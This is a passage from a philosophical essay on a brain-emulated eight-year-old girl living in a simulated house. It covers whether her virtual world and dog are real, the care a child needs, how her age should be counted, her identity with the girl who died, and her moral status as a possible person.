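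The make-believe reading is plausible for the man at the computer because he has another body, which stays in the chair. The emulated girl's brain model controls only the virtual body and gets signals from no other, so when she reports that she ran to the gate, there is no motionless second body to make the report false. Fisher notes that headset users can have the illusion that a virtual body is theirs, but it is hard to see what the girl would be wrong about if she believed the virtual body was hers.

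*The Virtual Isn't Real* gives two reasons to doubt that virtual environments are real. The first is that virtual reality may trick a person's senses but can't feed them or let them use the toilet, so anyone in a headset still depends on a physical body. This applies to the visiting parents, who will eventually need to eat, but not in the same way to the emulated girl. Her hunger comes from the body simulator, and virtual food relieves it if the program works well, though she still depends on electricity from outside the simulation.

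The paper's other reason is that an emulated body would be a kind of program and not a kind of body, just as a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram and not a kind of tiger. This is the fifth mark again, and the point is correct if "body" means living tissue. Seth and others who think experience requires a living body will consider it decisive. But a body also lets a child act, signals when something is wrong, and limits what she can do. An emulated body can do all of these, though somebody chose its limits. If an engineer abolished her hunger or made her unable to fall over, she would have a body in a weaker sense, because it would no longer give her anything to learn to manage.

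### Two children and the word "dog"

Suppose a second emulation lives in the house next door. The laboratory made it from the brain of a newborn who died, and the child, now also eight, has grown up inside the computer. She plays with the same spaniel. Both children point at it and call it a dog, but they may not mean the same thing by the word.

The reason comes from a thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1981. A brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and a computer sends it the signals it would receive in a normal life. Putnam held that a word refers to something only if the speaker has the right causal connection with it. A brain that has always been in the vat has no such connection with physical trees or vats, so its word "tree" refers, if it refers to anything, to whatever in the computer causes its experiences of trees. Putnam concluded that such a brain could never truly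 think "I am a brain in a vat", since its word "vat" wouldn't refer to the vat it was in.

His argument doesn't apply to a brain taken from a normal adult last week. That brain learned its words from physical trees and vats, and it can still refer to them. The emulated girl is like that brain. Her word "dog" traces back, through the scan and the brain of the girl who died, to a physical spaniel. She is therefore right if she says the virtual dog isn't a real dog. If she points at it and calls it a dog, she is either wrong or speaking loosely, as people do when they point at a photograph.

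The girl next door learned the word "dog" from digital dogs. On Putnam's account, the word refers to digital dogs when she uses it, so what she says about the spaniel is true. If someone showed her a video of a physical dog and explained that it was made of flesh, she might reasonably decide it was a strange imitation of a dog.

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers defends a similar view against the philosopher Terry Horgan, who thinks that someone in a lifelong simulation would be wrong about nearly everything around her. Horgan argues that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, which nothing in a computer has. Chalmers grants part of this. We may experience redness as a simple quality spread over an apple, and physics includes no such quality, but apples are still red because they have whatever property normally causes those experiences. He treats space the same way.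 For the girl next door, the garden is ten metres long if something in the program does what length does, such as determining how many steps she needs to cross it.

In practice the two vocabularies would not stay so separate. Putnam also argued that people rely on others to fix what their words refer to, as most of us rely on experts to tell elms from beeches. The girl next door learned to talk partly from visitors who meant physical dogs, and if she intends to use the word as they do, hers may refer to physical dogs too. After ten years with a digital spaniel, the emulated girl's word may come to refer to digital dogs, perhaps with no exact day on which it changes.

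If a psychologist asked both children whether they had a real dog, one could say "no" and the other "yes", and both could be right. The emulated girl has also lost the old spaniel, which her neighbour never had. She may miss it and find the new one a poor replacement, while her neighbour is perfectly content with the new one.

A dog is a harder case than a table in one respect, since most people think dogs have feelings. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, separates knowledge that depends on other minds from knowledge that doesn't. Chalmers's defence of simulated tables relies on their having the right structure, and Helton argues that this defence doesn't extend to minds. If the spaniel runs on a few hundred rules, the girl next door may know exactly where it is and still be wrong to think it is pleased to see her.

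### Parents, playmates and scripts

Of the girl's companions, her parents are the simplest case. Her mother appears in the house as a virtual figure, but a living woman controls the figure and hears what her daughter says. She uses it to visit, as she might use a telephone to talk. Another emulated child would be as real a companion as the girl herself, so anyone who thinks the girl is conscious has the same reason to think that a friend emulated to the same standard is conscious.

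Many of the other people in the child's world may be scripts. Filling a classroom with animated figures run by language models would be far cheaper for the laboratory than emulating thirty brains, and the laboratory might also think it kinder. Helton argues, as Chalmers reports, that people who build simulations could have ethical reasons to leave most of the inhabitants without minds, to avoid unnecessary suffering. She thinks life in such a world would be very bad for many of us, since so much of what we value involves knowing other people.

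Chalmers agrees that a life among companions without minds would be bad, but he thinks the main loss would be the minds themselves, not knowledge of them. Someone who believes for no good reason that her friends have minds, and happens to be right, lacks knowledge. She is still only slightly worse off than someone who knows, and much better off than someone whose friends have no minds. He adds that some people, such as a gardener or a mathematician, may get a great deal of value from things that aren't social. He also thinks it arguable that companions with unconscious mental states could support some social life.

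On this view, a scripted playmate called Mia fails the emulated girl even if both seem to be enjoying themselves, because the girl may tell Mia her secrets and nobody hears them. However, a scripted playmate isn't always bad. Children enjoy dolls, puppets and imaginary friends, and an eight-year-old who knew that Mia was a clever puppet could play with her as one.

Deceiving the girl about Mia would be a further harm. Suppose she has plenty of conscious friends, but the laboratory has falsely told her that Mia is a child like her. She stays behind to comfort Mia and misses an evening with her father. She has given up something she valued for someone who didn't exist, because the people she relied on misled her. If she finds out, she has reason to doubt everyone else in the house, including her mother. Someone who thinks that only unpleasant experiences can harm us will deny that she is worse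 off before she finds out. But even on that view the laboratory is taking a serious risk, because it has to keep the secret for as long as she lives.

The opposite mistake could be worse. If the laboratory wrongly told the child that the girl next door was a script, she might lock the girl in the shed to see what happened. Children learn how to treat people partly from what adults tell them about who can be hurt, and here the harm from a false answer would fall on someone else.

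The laboratory would be most tempted to imitate the parents. On evenings when they couldn't visit, it could send in simulated parents whose speech was generated by models of how the real ones talk. Digital twins have so far missed much of what is individual about people, so a daughter might notice. If she didn't, she would spend those evenings loving a program she took for her parents, while they were at home and believed she was asleep.

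The house could also give her false beliefs. Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation that contains a single city, with a screen at the edge and false memories for anyone who seems to have travelled beyond it. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, doubts that such small worlds would work, because generating detailed, convincing memories of all the places and people outside takes something close to simulating them. The emulated girl's memories of her first eight years don't have to be generated, because they came from a physical childhood. A laboratory could therefore start her in a single house and truthfully tell her that the rest of the world was elsewhere, but it would have more trouble inventing a day at school that never happened. Chalmers classes direct tampering with memory as mind control, a separate problem from simulation, since someone could in principle do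 it to a biological brain as well.

He also points out that an attempt to deceive may fail. If engineers built the girl next door's world to trick her into believing in tables, they would have made a philosophical mistake, because on his view her world does contain tables. A lie about whether Mia has a mind would still succeed, because that doesn't depend on what the word "table" refers to or on whether the child grew up inside that world.

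### What a home has to do for a child

A real house can still be a terrible place to grow up. The best evidence on how much surroundings matter in the first years of life comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in 2000. Romania then still kept many abandoned children in large institutions, where a single carer might look after a dozen or more children and carers changed every shift.

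The team chose 136 children from six institutions, aged between about six months and two and a half years. They randomly assigned half to foster families, whom the project recruited, trained and paid, and the other half to care as usual. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families. Random assignment matters because foster parents who choose for themselves may pick the healthiest children, making it impossible to tell whether the families helped. Almost no foster care existed in Bucharest at the time, so the assignment took no child out of a family, and the team didn't stop children in the care-as-usual group from leaving an institution if a place came up elsewhere.

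Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, tested the children at four and a half. The average IQ was 73 in the group assigned to usual care, 81 in the foster group and 109 among children who had always lived with their families. The team counted each child in the group assigned by lot, even though many in the usual-care group had left the institutions by then, so the 8-point gap probably understates the effect of foster care. Children who moved to a foster family before they were 18 months old averaged about 85, while those who moved after 30 months averaged about 72, no better than the usual-care group. The comparison by age is less secure because the team assigned foster care by lot, but not the age at which a child entered it.

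Foster care also changed how children related to their caregivers. In *Placement in foster care enhances quality of attachment among young institutionalized children*, Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues (2010) assessed attachment when the children were three and a half. A securely attached child uses a familiar adult as a base to explore from and goes to that adult for comfort. About 49% of the children in foster care were securely attached, compared with 18% of those in usual care and 65% of those in their own families.

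Nobody has raised an emulated child, so applying any of this to one is an inference. It assumes that the model reproduces how experience shapes a young brain, which is among the hardest things to copy. If it does, the inference is strongest for the girl next door, who spent her first years inside the computer. The emulated girl first lived with a family for eight years. Neglect could still hurt her badly, but we can't tell how much from the Bucharest figures.

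They do suggest that food, shelter and adults in the building aren't enough. The institutions were short of talk, play and individual attention, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these shortages, so a cautious laboratory would have to supply all three. The same few people would need to respond to the child each day, promptly and in a way that fitted what she had just done. Things in the house would also have to react to her, even when she used them in ways no programmer had planned. As she grew, the space would have to get larger and the problems in it harder.

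The parents' evening visits fall far short of this. They last three hours, so the child is without her parents for the other twenty-one, including at breakfast and during any nightmares. A slow computer could make the visits much shorter for her. If the model ran as slowly as the Chinese simulation of 86 billion neurons, she would experience a three-hour visit as less than three minutes, and her mother's voice would be much too fast to follow unless the laboratory slowed it down. A newborn emulated at that speed could spend her infancy almost alone even if her parents were devoted to her.

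Scripted carers could fill the gap, and they might respond more patiently than one tired adult with twelve babies. In the Bucharest study, every carer in the institutions was conscious and many of the children still did badly, so the presence of other minds isn't sufficient for normal development. The study had no group with attentive carers who lacked minds, so it can't show whether other minds are necessary or whether scripted carers would work. If development requires only responsive care, the girl next door could learn to talk, pass every test for her age and run for comfort to a nurse who felt nothing for her.

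## Whether the emulated individual would be a child, and which child

What a home must provide for a child is relevant here only if the emulated girl is a child. Even if she has a mind that works much like an eight-year-old's, a lawyer or a biologist might say she isn't a child, and might be using the word correctly.

People agree that children differ from adults in some important way, but disagree about what the difference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* quotes the philosopher David Archard, who says that anyone who recognises such a difference has a concept of childhood, while a view about what it consists in is a conception of childhood. The choice of conception rarely matters for a biological eight-year-old girl, because she is young, immature, dependent and under age. The emulated girl may be only some of these things.

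### Four accounts of a child

On a broadly Aristotelian account that is still common, a child is an immature human organism that will by nature develop the form and functions of a normal adult, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* summarises it. The emulated girl isn't an organism, so on this account she isn't a child, just as a virtual kitten is plausibly not a kitten. Giving her an emulated body that grew taller every year wouldn't make her one, because that body wouldn't be alive either.

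This is right as biology, but it leaves out much of what people care about when they call someone a child. If Martians had young who played games and needed looking after, we would probably call them children without asking about their species. The Martians would be organisms and the emulated girl would not, but once we grant that she has a mind, it is hard to see why that difference should decide the matter. Vaccinating a child responds to her biology, but teaching her to read or making her go to bed responds to her mind.

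The philosopher Gareth Matthews objected to a related habit of describing children as adults who lack certain abilities. For instance, children are better than adults at learning a second language. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls children and adults different forms of *Homo sapiens*, with minds that evolved to do different things. A good emulation of an eight-year-old would copy her strengths as well as her limitations.

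Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, looks to the child's mind to explain what makes someone a child. She starts from the fact that treating someone like a child is normally wrong unless the person is one. For example, a husband who decides when his wife goes to bed is acting as if her life weren't hers to lead. Schapiro asks what about a child could make such treatment acceptable.

Schapiro's answer draws on Kant's description of people living without a government, who have disputes but no authority to settle them. A child similarly has conflicting desires but no settled principles for deciding between them. On Schapiro's view, she lacks both good judgement and the ability to make choices that are fully her own. PLATO's *what is a child*, a blog post about the article, explains that Schapiro's adult can "speak in her own voice", while a child is still trying on different selves, partly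 through play. The emulated girl wants to stay up, and she also wants her father to be pleased with her. If she has no settled way of deciding between the two, she is a child on Schapiro's view, even though her brain is emulated.

Cormier and Rossi (2022), in *Being a Child*, test this account on Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who announced at 13 that she would sail round the world alone. She convinced a court that she was competent to make her own choices, and set off shortly before she turned 15. The account seems to imply that Dekker was an adult, at least where sailing was concerned, though most people would call her an unusually independent child. Many adults, meanwhile, have never acted on a stable principle. Schapiro accepts that there will be borderline cases, and that people have to draw the line wherever it best serves their moral purposes. A girl of eight is far from that line, so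 the objection doesn't undermine the standard case.

A child can also be defined by her relationship to the people who look after her. *Special Agents* describes the relationship between parent and child as coercive and involuntary, and discusses the common defence that parents act as trustees. The emulated girl is in such a relationship, since her parents set her bedtime and she cannot leave the house. But dependence alone is too broad a test, because every emulation depends on whoever runs the computer. An operator could switch off an emulated fifty-year-old economist as easily as the girl.

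Being treated as a child doesn't make someone a child either. Cormier and Rossi imagine a man of 40 whom everyone takes for a child because of his odd appearance, and they sensibly say that he is only mistaken for one. On their account, a child is someone who, under the prevailing outlook of her society, is a fit subject for protective rules because she really has enough of the properties that are relevant under that outlook. These usually include age, limited strength, and a limited ability to control emotions and make independent decisions, though none of them is essential.

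The emulated girl would then be a child in a society that took her immaturity seriously, but not in one that regarded all emulations as software. That sounds odd, since the girl herself would be the same in both. However, Cormier and Rossi think that how a society *ought* to treat someone is an objective matter, which its outlook doesn't settle. Her parents would probably care more about how she ought to be treated than about whether her society counts her as a child.

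Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) defines a child as "every human being below the age of eighteen years", unless the law that applies to the child sets adulthood earlier. On the natural reading, a human being is a biological one, which excludes the emulated girl. The drafters disagreed about whether childhood starts at conception or at birth, and they resolved this by removing any reference to when it starts, according to GlobalChild's *Article 1*. A legislature could decide to include emulations, but it would then have to work out how old they were.

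### Nine by the calendar, eighteen by experience

For most people there is only one way to count a birthday. An emulation has at least two, because the laboratory can change the speed of the model or leave it switched off. For a girl scanned at eight,

calendar age = 8 + *p* + *t*,

experienced age = 8 + *s* × *t*,

where *p* is the number of years between her death and the first run, *t* is the number of calendar years since then, and *s* is the model's average speed compared with a living brain.

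Suppose the laboratory starts the model almost immediately, so that *p* is close to zero, and runs it at ten times normal speed for a year. The emulated girl is then 9 by the calendar, but she has lived 8 + 10 × 1 = 18 years. Her mother visits every evening, but the girl experiences about ten days between visits, and somebody else has done most of the work of raising her.

A slow computer has the opposite effect. The Chinese simulation of 86 billion neurons ran 65 times slower than real time at its faster speed. At that rate, the emulated girl would turn 18 by the calendar after ten years but would have lived only eight weeks since she first woke. Storing her brain before emulating it can have the same effect. If slicing and tracing it took ten years, a law that counted age from the original girl's birth would class the emulated girl as an adult when she first woke, even though she would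 still have the mind of an eight-year-old.

A law that counted her age from the emulation's first run would class her as a newborn, even though she could already play cards. Cormier and Rossi use a similar case to argue against defining childhood by calendar age. If scientists made a fully developed adult in a laboratory, that person would be a newborn by the calendar but obviously not a child.

How much the girl has experienced is a better guide to her maturity than how many calendar years have passed, but ten years of experience would make her an adult only if her model brain also matured correctly. Otherwise she might have ten more years of memories and still have an eight-year-old's self-control.

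The law can ordinarily rely on birthdays because age goes fairly reliably with ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists serious problems with testing each person instead. The number of tests would be enormous, people would disagree about what to test, and the results would be open to bias and corruption. Changing an emulation's speed breaks the link between birthdays and ability. The computer could count how many seconds the emulated child had lived, but a legislature would still need some evidence that she had grown up.

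Emile Ratelband asked a Dutch court to lower his legal age by 20 years because he felt 49. BioEdge reports that the judges left him free to feel younger but refused to change his date of birth because doing so would erase 20 years of official records. Räsänen (2019), in *Moral case for legal age change*, argues that some people should be able to change their legal age, provided they sincerely feel a different age, others recognise their bodies as being a different age, and the change is likely to protect them from discrimination.

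*Age change, official age and fairness in health* (2020) raises the objection that calendar age is a better proxy. This works well against Ratelband, who had lived through every year on his birth certificate. But the girl running at ten times speed has lived through nine years that her birth certificate leaves out, so the objection works poorly against her.

The table shows some of the ways in which her ages could come apart after one calendar year, ignoring any time in storage.

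| How the laboratory runs her | Age by the calendar | Age by experience | What she is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 9 | 9 | Nine, if the model matures correctly |
| Ten times normal speed | 9 | 18 | Grown up, on the same condition |
| 65 times slower than normal | 9 | 8 years and 6 days | Eight |
| Paused all year | 9 | 8 | A stored file |
| Reset every night | 9 | 8 years and 1 day, 365 times over | Eight |
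| Unable to learn | 9 | 9 | Eight, with no lasting memory of the year |

### Paused, reset or unable to learn

Pausing the emulation stops every modelled neuron and leaves a file of numbers in which nothing happens, whereas a sleeping child's brain stays active all night. Even someone who is sure that the running emulation is a child has no reason to think the file has experiences, so the paused emulation is a record of a child.

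It is an unusual record, though, because an operator can turn it back into a child, and she won't notice the gap. An adjourned game of chess is similar. The players write down the position and go home, but the game isn't over. If they never come back, the paper only shows where the game stopped. Whether the parents should say "our daughter is asleep" or "we have a recording of our daughter" seems to depend partly on whether anyone is going to restart the emulation.

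Resetting is different because the model keeps running. Suppose the laboratory saves the girl's state one morning and reloads it every morning after. She learns a new card game and gets better at it by the evening, but the next day she has no memory of it. On any one day she is a child who learns and needs looking after, but over the year she is an arrested child, because the laboratory keeps undoing her growth. Schapiro thinks that children have to work their way out of childhood and that adults mustn't treat them as a "permanent underclass", but the resets keep this girl from making lasting progress towards adulthood.

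It is hard to say how much life she has had, because the computer has produced a year of experience but nobody remembers more than a day of it. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same conscious life *N* times, one after another, is worth roughly *N* times as much as running it once, or only about the same because there is only one life. His repeats are identical because each emulation is cut off from the outside world and gets the same inputs. The girl's days differ because her parents say different things on their visits. If they stopped coming and the house started each day in the same state, her days could become identical too, and Kent's question would then apply to her, with a single day as the repeated life.

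An emulation with fixed synapses keeps the abilities it has but never develops new ones. On the Aristotelian account, a child has the potential to grow up, which this girl lacks. Biological children who are dying raise the same difficulty. Cormier and Rossi describe the usual fix, which is to say that a child is at a stage that leads to adulthood "in statistically normal circumstances". But nobody knows what is normal for an emulation. If most emulated children learn, this girl is a child with a severe disability. If none of them do, nothing like her ever grows up, and the fix doesn't help.

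Either way, it makes more sense to call her an arrested child. A biological girl of eight who lost the ability to form lasting memories would still be a child, however many other girls had lost it too. But that girl's body would grow into a woman's, while the emulated girl could keep the gap in her front teeth for ever. After thirty years, the emulated girl's age would be the only thing on Cormier and Rossi's list that had changed.

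How bad it is to stay eight depends on how valuable childhood is. The philosopher Anca Gheaus contrasts a "deficiency view", on which immaturity makes children significantly worse off, with the view that childhood has special goods of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of such goods, including unstructured play and freedom from serious responsibility. If childhood is mainly a deficiency, there is some reason to run the girl at ten times speed so that her childhood ends sooner. If it has goods of its own, a long childhood could be good, but a girl who can't remember yesterday's game would miss much of what makes it so.

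### Scanning a child, scanning a fetus, growing an embryo

The emulated girl has memories because the laboratory scanned an eight-year-old. McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, describes several ways to make a young emulation, and some of these emulations would start with far fewer memories.

McCluskey thinks the main obstacle to scanning a child is the law. He expects nearly every country to treat the destructive scanning of a healthy person as murder, so a child who has already died is an obvious candidate. A very rich family might upload together and defend including the children as a way of keeping the family whole. A small country might permit uploading in return for money from corporations, but he doubts that even there the minimum age would go much below 16 until many people had uploaded.

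Researchers working with aborted fetuses face much less regulation than those working with children. McCluskey also thinks that brains late in pregnancy are developed enough to be about as valuable to upload as adult ones. An emulated fetus would have few or no memories and would do nearly all its growing inside the computer, so its development would depend heavily on the engineers getting the rules of growth right. It would never be born in the usual sense, so under a law that counted age from birth, the laboratory would have to choose a moment to count as birth, perhaps when it replaced the simulated womb with a simulated cot.

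The last route is to model an embryo and let it develop, which requires no individual brain to copy. McCluskey guesses that this is two to five times as hard as ordinary uploading, because the model needs more kinds of cell and small errors in modelling cell division could build up over many divisions. Researchers would also have to observe real fetuses developing at a resolution finer than a single cell, though chimpanzee embryos might supply much of the data. They could, however, try large numbers of emulated embryos until some model worked. McCluskey expects the technique to arrive after adult uploading, because investors would have to wait years for a child to become productive.

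A child grown from an emulated embryo couldn't be a copy or portrait of a dead girl, because no such girl ever existed. If it had a mind that was still unformed, it would be a child on Schapiro's account as clearly as the emulated girl is. It wouldn't be one on the organism account, since modelled cells aren't living cells. That is awkward for anyone who holds the organism account because they think growing up is what matters, since this child would have done all of its growing, starting as an embryo.

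### Whether she would be the girl who died

The question of which earlier child an emulation is arises in the standard case, where the parents' daughter has died and the emulated girl calls them Mum and Dad, but not for the embryo's emulation. The parents want to know whether the emulated girl is numerically the same as their daughter, meaning one and the same girl, or only exactly like her. Two copies of a novel can be exactly alike and still be separate objects, so that damaging one leaves the other intact.

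Some philosophers think that whether someone remains the same person depends on psychological continuity. Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* describes the version of this view that Derek Parfit developed from John Locke's theory of memory. Two stages of a life are directly connected if the later one remembers an experience of the earlier one, carries out an intention the earlier one formed, or still has the same belief or desire. Continuity is a chain of such connections. At eight the girl remembered being six, and at six she remembered being four, so at eight she was continuous with her four-year-old self even if she no longer remembered anything from that age.

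The emulated girl has the original's memory of the beach and the same wish to see her mother, so she is psychologically continuous with the girl who died. A child's continuity over time depends more than an adult's on a chain of overlapping connections like these, because an eight-year-old will probably lose most of her present plans and many of her beliefs by the time she grows up. An emulated newborn would have very few connections with the baby who died, though a preference for her mother's voice may be one.

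Yet people readily say that a woman of thirty was once a particular newborn, although she remembers nothing of that time. This is a good reason to consider bodily continuity instead. On this view, a person is a living body and lasts as long as that body lives, even though food and air gradually replace its matter. The girl's body died in hospital, and the laboratory later sliced her brain. The emulated girl is therefore somebody else on this view, however well she remembers the beach.

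Bodily continuity is harder to apply to the girl whose surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time. None of her original brain tissue was left at the end, but it is hard to name an operation after which she was no longer the same girl. Some people think gradual replacement would preserve a person and scanning would not, even if both produced exactly the same brain. That view is defensible because identity can depend on history. Two pots can be exactly alike even though your grandmother made only one of them. Whether someone is in pain now probably doesn't depend on history in this way.

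Kent thinks there may be undiscovered facts about identity, as there once were about fatherhood. Centuries ago, if a woman had slept with two men and one of them accepted the role of father, people could reasonably have said that he was the father and that nothing further could settle the question. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact, which matters a great deal to some families and not at all to others. A future science of consciousness might similarly show that a typical emulation on an ordinary computer doesn't share its original's identity. But Kent allows that no discovery could refute a definition of identity based on continuity, just as the discovery of DNA didn't show that adoptive fathers aren't fathers.

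Velleman improves on Parfit's account in a way that matters to the laboratory. He argues that his memory of visiting the Empire State Building at six is a memory of himself because it carries a trace of what that boy saw, not because of any resemblance. By contrast, when he dreamed of being the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the dream was about Wittgenstein only because it included the thought that he was Wittgenstein. Velleman compares the memory to a photograph scanned into a computer. The picture on the screen is still of the Empire State Building, even if the copying has distorted it.

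By that test, the emulated girl's memory of the beach could be a real memory of the original girl's holiday if it came from the scan. It would fail the test if the engineers couldn't recover the memory from the original girl's synapses and instead tuned the circuits to match the family's account. Even if the details were exact, the emulated girl would then be more like Velleman in his dream, picturing a holiday from the point of view of a girl she had only heard about.

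### Two copies

If the laboratory runs the model on two computers, the two emulated girls can't both be the girl who died. If both were her, they would be a single girl, but one can be in the bath while the other is asleep.

Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, compares uploading a mind twice with the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins, which happens in about 1 in 200 early embryos. Neither twin is numerically the same as the embryo they came from. The blogger answers both yes and no to the question of whether the embryo survives.

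Copying is a serious problem for anyone who equates identity with psychological continuity, because *A* and *B* are both continuous with *G*. Defenders of this view could add that continuity counts only when there is a single successor. But if *A* has lived with the parents for a year when a technician starts *B* elsewhere, most people would find it hard to believe that *A* then stops being their daughter, or turns out never to have been, because of a machine she has never heard of.

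Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. In his best-known example, a scanner records his body, and another machine builds an exact replica of him on Mars. The scan leaves him alive but damages his heart, so he has only a few days to live. The replica promises him that it will look after his family and finish his book. Parfit thought that this prospect was about as good as ordinary survival, although he admitted that this was hard to believe. He thought it would be much less good if the replica had been living its own life for forty years.

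Velleman thinks there is a good reason this is hard to believe. The man on Earth and the replica inherited the same past, but the replica can't remember anything the man experiences now. On his view, what matters in survival is being able to pass experiences on to someone who will remember them from the inside. The girl who died could pass her experiences on to both *A* and *B*, but *A* and *B* can't pass theirs on to each other.

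The same disagreement applies to the girl whom the laboratory resets every night. Tomorrow's girl will never remember today. Parfit would presumably say that losing one day makes little difference, since tomorrow's girl shares everything up to this morning. If Velleman is right, the girl is in the same position every evening as the man with the damaged heart.

This is separate from whether an emulation is a child. Suppose the laboratory runs *A* at normal speed and *B* at ten times that speed, and both models mature correctly. After a year, *A* is a nine-year-old and *B* has lived for 18 years. They began as exact copies and can trace their histories back to the same dead girl equally well, but only *A* is still a child who needs an adult to look after her.

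### What philosophers and practitioners think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers included a question on whether replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave another answer.

The majority against the parents is less clear than it looks because the question combines two problems. A philosopher may have answered "death" because the emulation would be a different person or because it would be nobody at all. The psychological view of what makes someone the same person over time was the most popular, at 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for the view that identity is some further fact. But only 33.0% favoured functionalism about consciousness, so many of the others probably doubted that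 an emulation would have a mind.

Another question in the same survey avoids most of that doubt. It concerned a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter, which leaves a living brain at the end. The answers were close to an even split, with 40.1% choosing death and 35.2% choosing survival. Different groups of philosophers answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough. But the teletransporter result is the better guide for anyone who already grants that the emulated girl has a mind.

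People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them whether whole-brain emulation would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not.

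Although 73% of respondents at least leaned towards revival, this is weak evidence of opinion in general. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people, through their own networks and a conference on the subject, and fewer than half replied. Someone who thought the enterprise hopeless would be unlikely to work in it. Respondents also had to imagine that the emulation was done optimally, with brain-like hardware if necessary, which removes several doubts a philosopher might have.

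Many customers seem to agree with the practitioners. In Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared just as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as about the person they were now. The report's author found this baffling.

McKenzie and colleagues note that supporters of uploading disagree about copies. Some think a copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it branches off, so deleting it would be a death. Others think a person consists mainly of memories, and that deleting a copy may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere. The parents would need to know which view the laboratory held before letting it make a backup.

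All these respondents were adults, and none of the questions was about a child. Asking the emulated girl wouldn't settle anything either. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone keen on uploading would still be keen, while an emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was running on. The girl was eight and probably had no opinion. She wakes up in what looks like her own bedroom, remembers being ill, and assumes she is the same girl who was ill.

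## Whether it would be a person, and how to treat it while that is unsettled

The emulated girl could be mistaken about who she is and still be a person, with the full moral status of a human individual. If she is a person, deleting her would kill her, and leaving her alone in the house all day would be neglect. If she has no experiences, her parents are spending their evenings and savings on something that can't benefit from them. She might also fall in between and matter about as much as a mouse does.

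### When a model is detailed enough to be somebody

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, imagines an AI that tries to predict people as accurately as it can. To calculate the path of Uranus, astronomers had to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and an AI might have to follow a simplified person in the same way. Yudkowsky thinks the most accurate model of someone may be detailed enough to be a person itself. A very detailed model of him might not be him, but if asked, it would say it was conscious for much the same reason that he does. The AI might also test millions of these models as rival hypotheses, and each one would die when the AI rejected it.

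This won't persuade anyone who thinks a mind needs living tissue or the right physical connections. For everyone else, it means the laboratory should have started worrying before the emulated girl first woke. Her engineers had to guess many settings that the scan didn't reveal, run the model, see what went wrong and try again, and each version they threw away might have been a confused child. Any simulated parents the laboratory gave her would raise the same worry, because the more closely a program imitates the girl's mother, the more likely it is to be a person too.

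Yudkowsky wants a test that would rule this out, which he calls a nonperson predicate. It gives every model a 0 or a 1, and it has to obey a single condition:

if *x* is a person, then *N*(*x*) = 1.

The test must give every person a 1, but it may also give a 1 to any number of models that aren't people. A 0 therefore guarantees that the model isn't a person. The laboratory could use several such tests, and a 0 from any of them would be enough. Yudkowsky admits that he has only trivial ones, such as a test that gives everything a 1.

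It would be easy to write a test that rules out consciousness in a script that plays a clip of crying, but ruling it out in the emulated girl would require a theory of consciousness. If integrated information theory is true, nothing that runs on an ordinary computer is conscious, so the test could rule out any emulation that runs on one. But the test would then be only as reliable as the theory, and nobody should be certain enough of that theory to risk harming a child.

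One reader of the post asked whether being a person is all or nothing, since he cared less about a dog than about a human and less still about a fly. Yudkowsky's test still works if personhood comes in degrees, provided someone picks a threshold. Some models that can suffer, such as a faithful emulation of a spaniel, would then score 0, so a score of 0 wouldn't make it acceptable to treat a model cruelly.

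### Looking for a relevant difference

Philosophers have a more general argument that doesn't mention prediction. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, put it in three steps:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible AIs don't differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
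3. Those AIs therefore deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do.

They have in mind an AI that reasons as people do and can feel joy and suffering. They propose that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status. A silicon brain would matter if it prevented the girl from feeling anything, but not simply because it was silicon. They also count past and future properties, and even what would have happened, so that their proposal can cover a fetus or someone with a brain injury.

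The philosopher David Gunkel objects to this argument in his book *Person, Thing, Robot*. Schwitzgebel (2023) replies that we don't have to know what moral status depends on, as long as we know some of the things it doesn't depend on, such as skin colour. That reply works for skin colour because hardly anyone still argues that it is relevant, but many people do argue that living tissue is.

The conclusion is also weaker than the parents need, because it covers only some possible AIs, which may not include the emulated girl. A follower of Searle could accept all three steps and still hold that she lacks consciousness, which would be a highly relevant difference. Anyone who grants that she is conscious will find the argument much harder to resist, because they must then identify some other relevant difference between her and a living eight-year-old girl.

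One candidate is that she owes her existence to the laboratory. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $10 a month to maintain. Its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be grateful for the two years it has had. They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday, when they decide to stop supporting him and buy a boat instead. They can't easily find anyone else to take him, so they kill him painlessly. They would never have had him if they had known they would be stuck with the bills, and he had eight good years.

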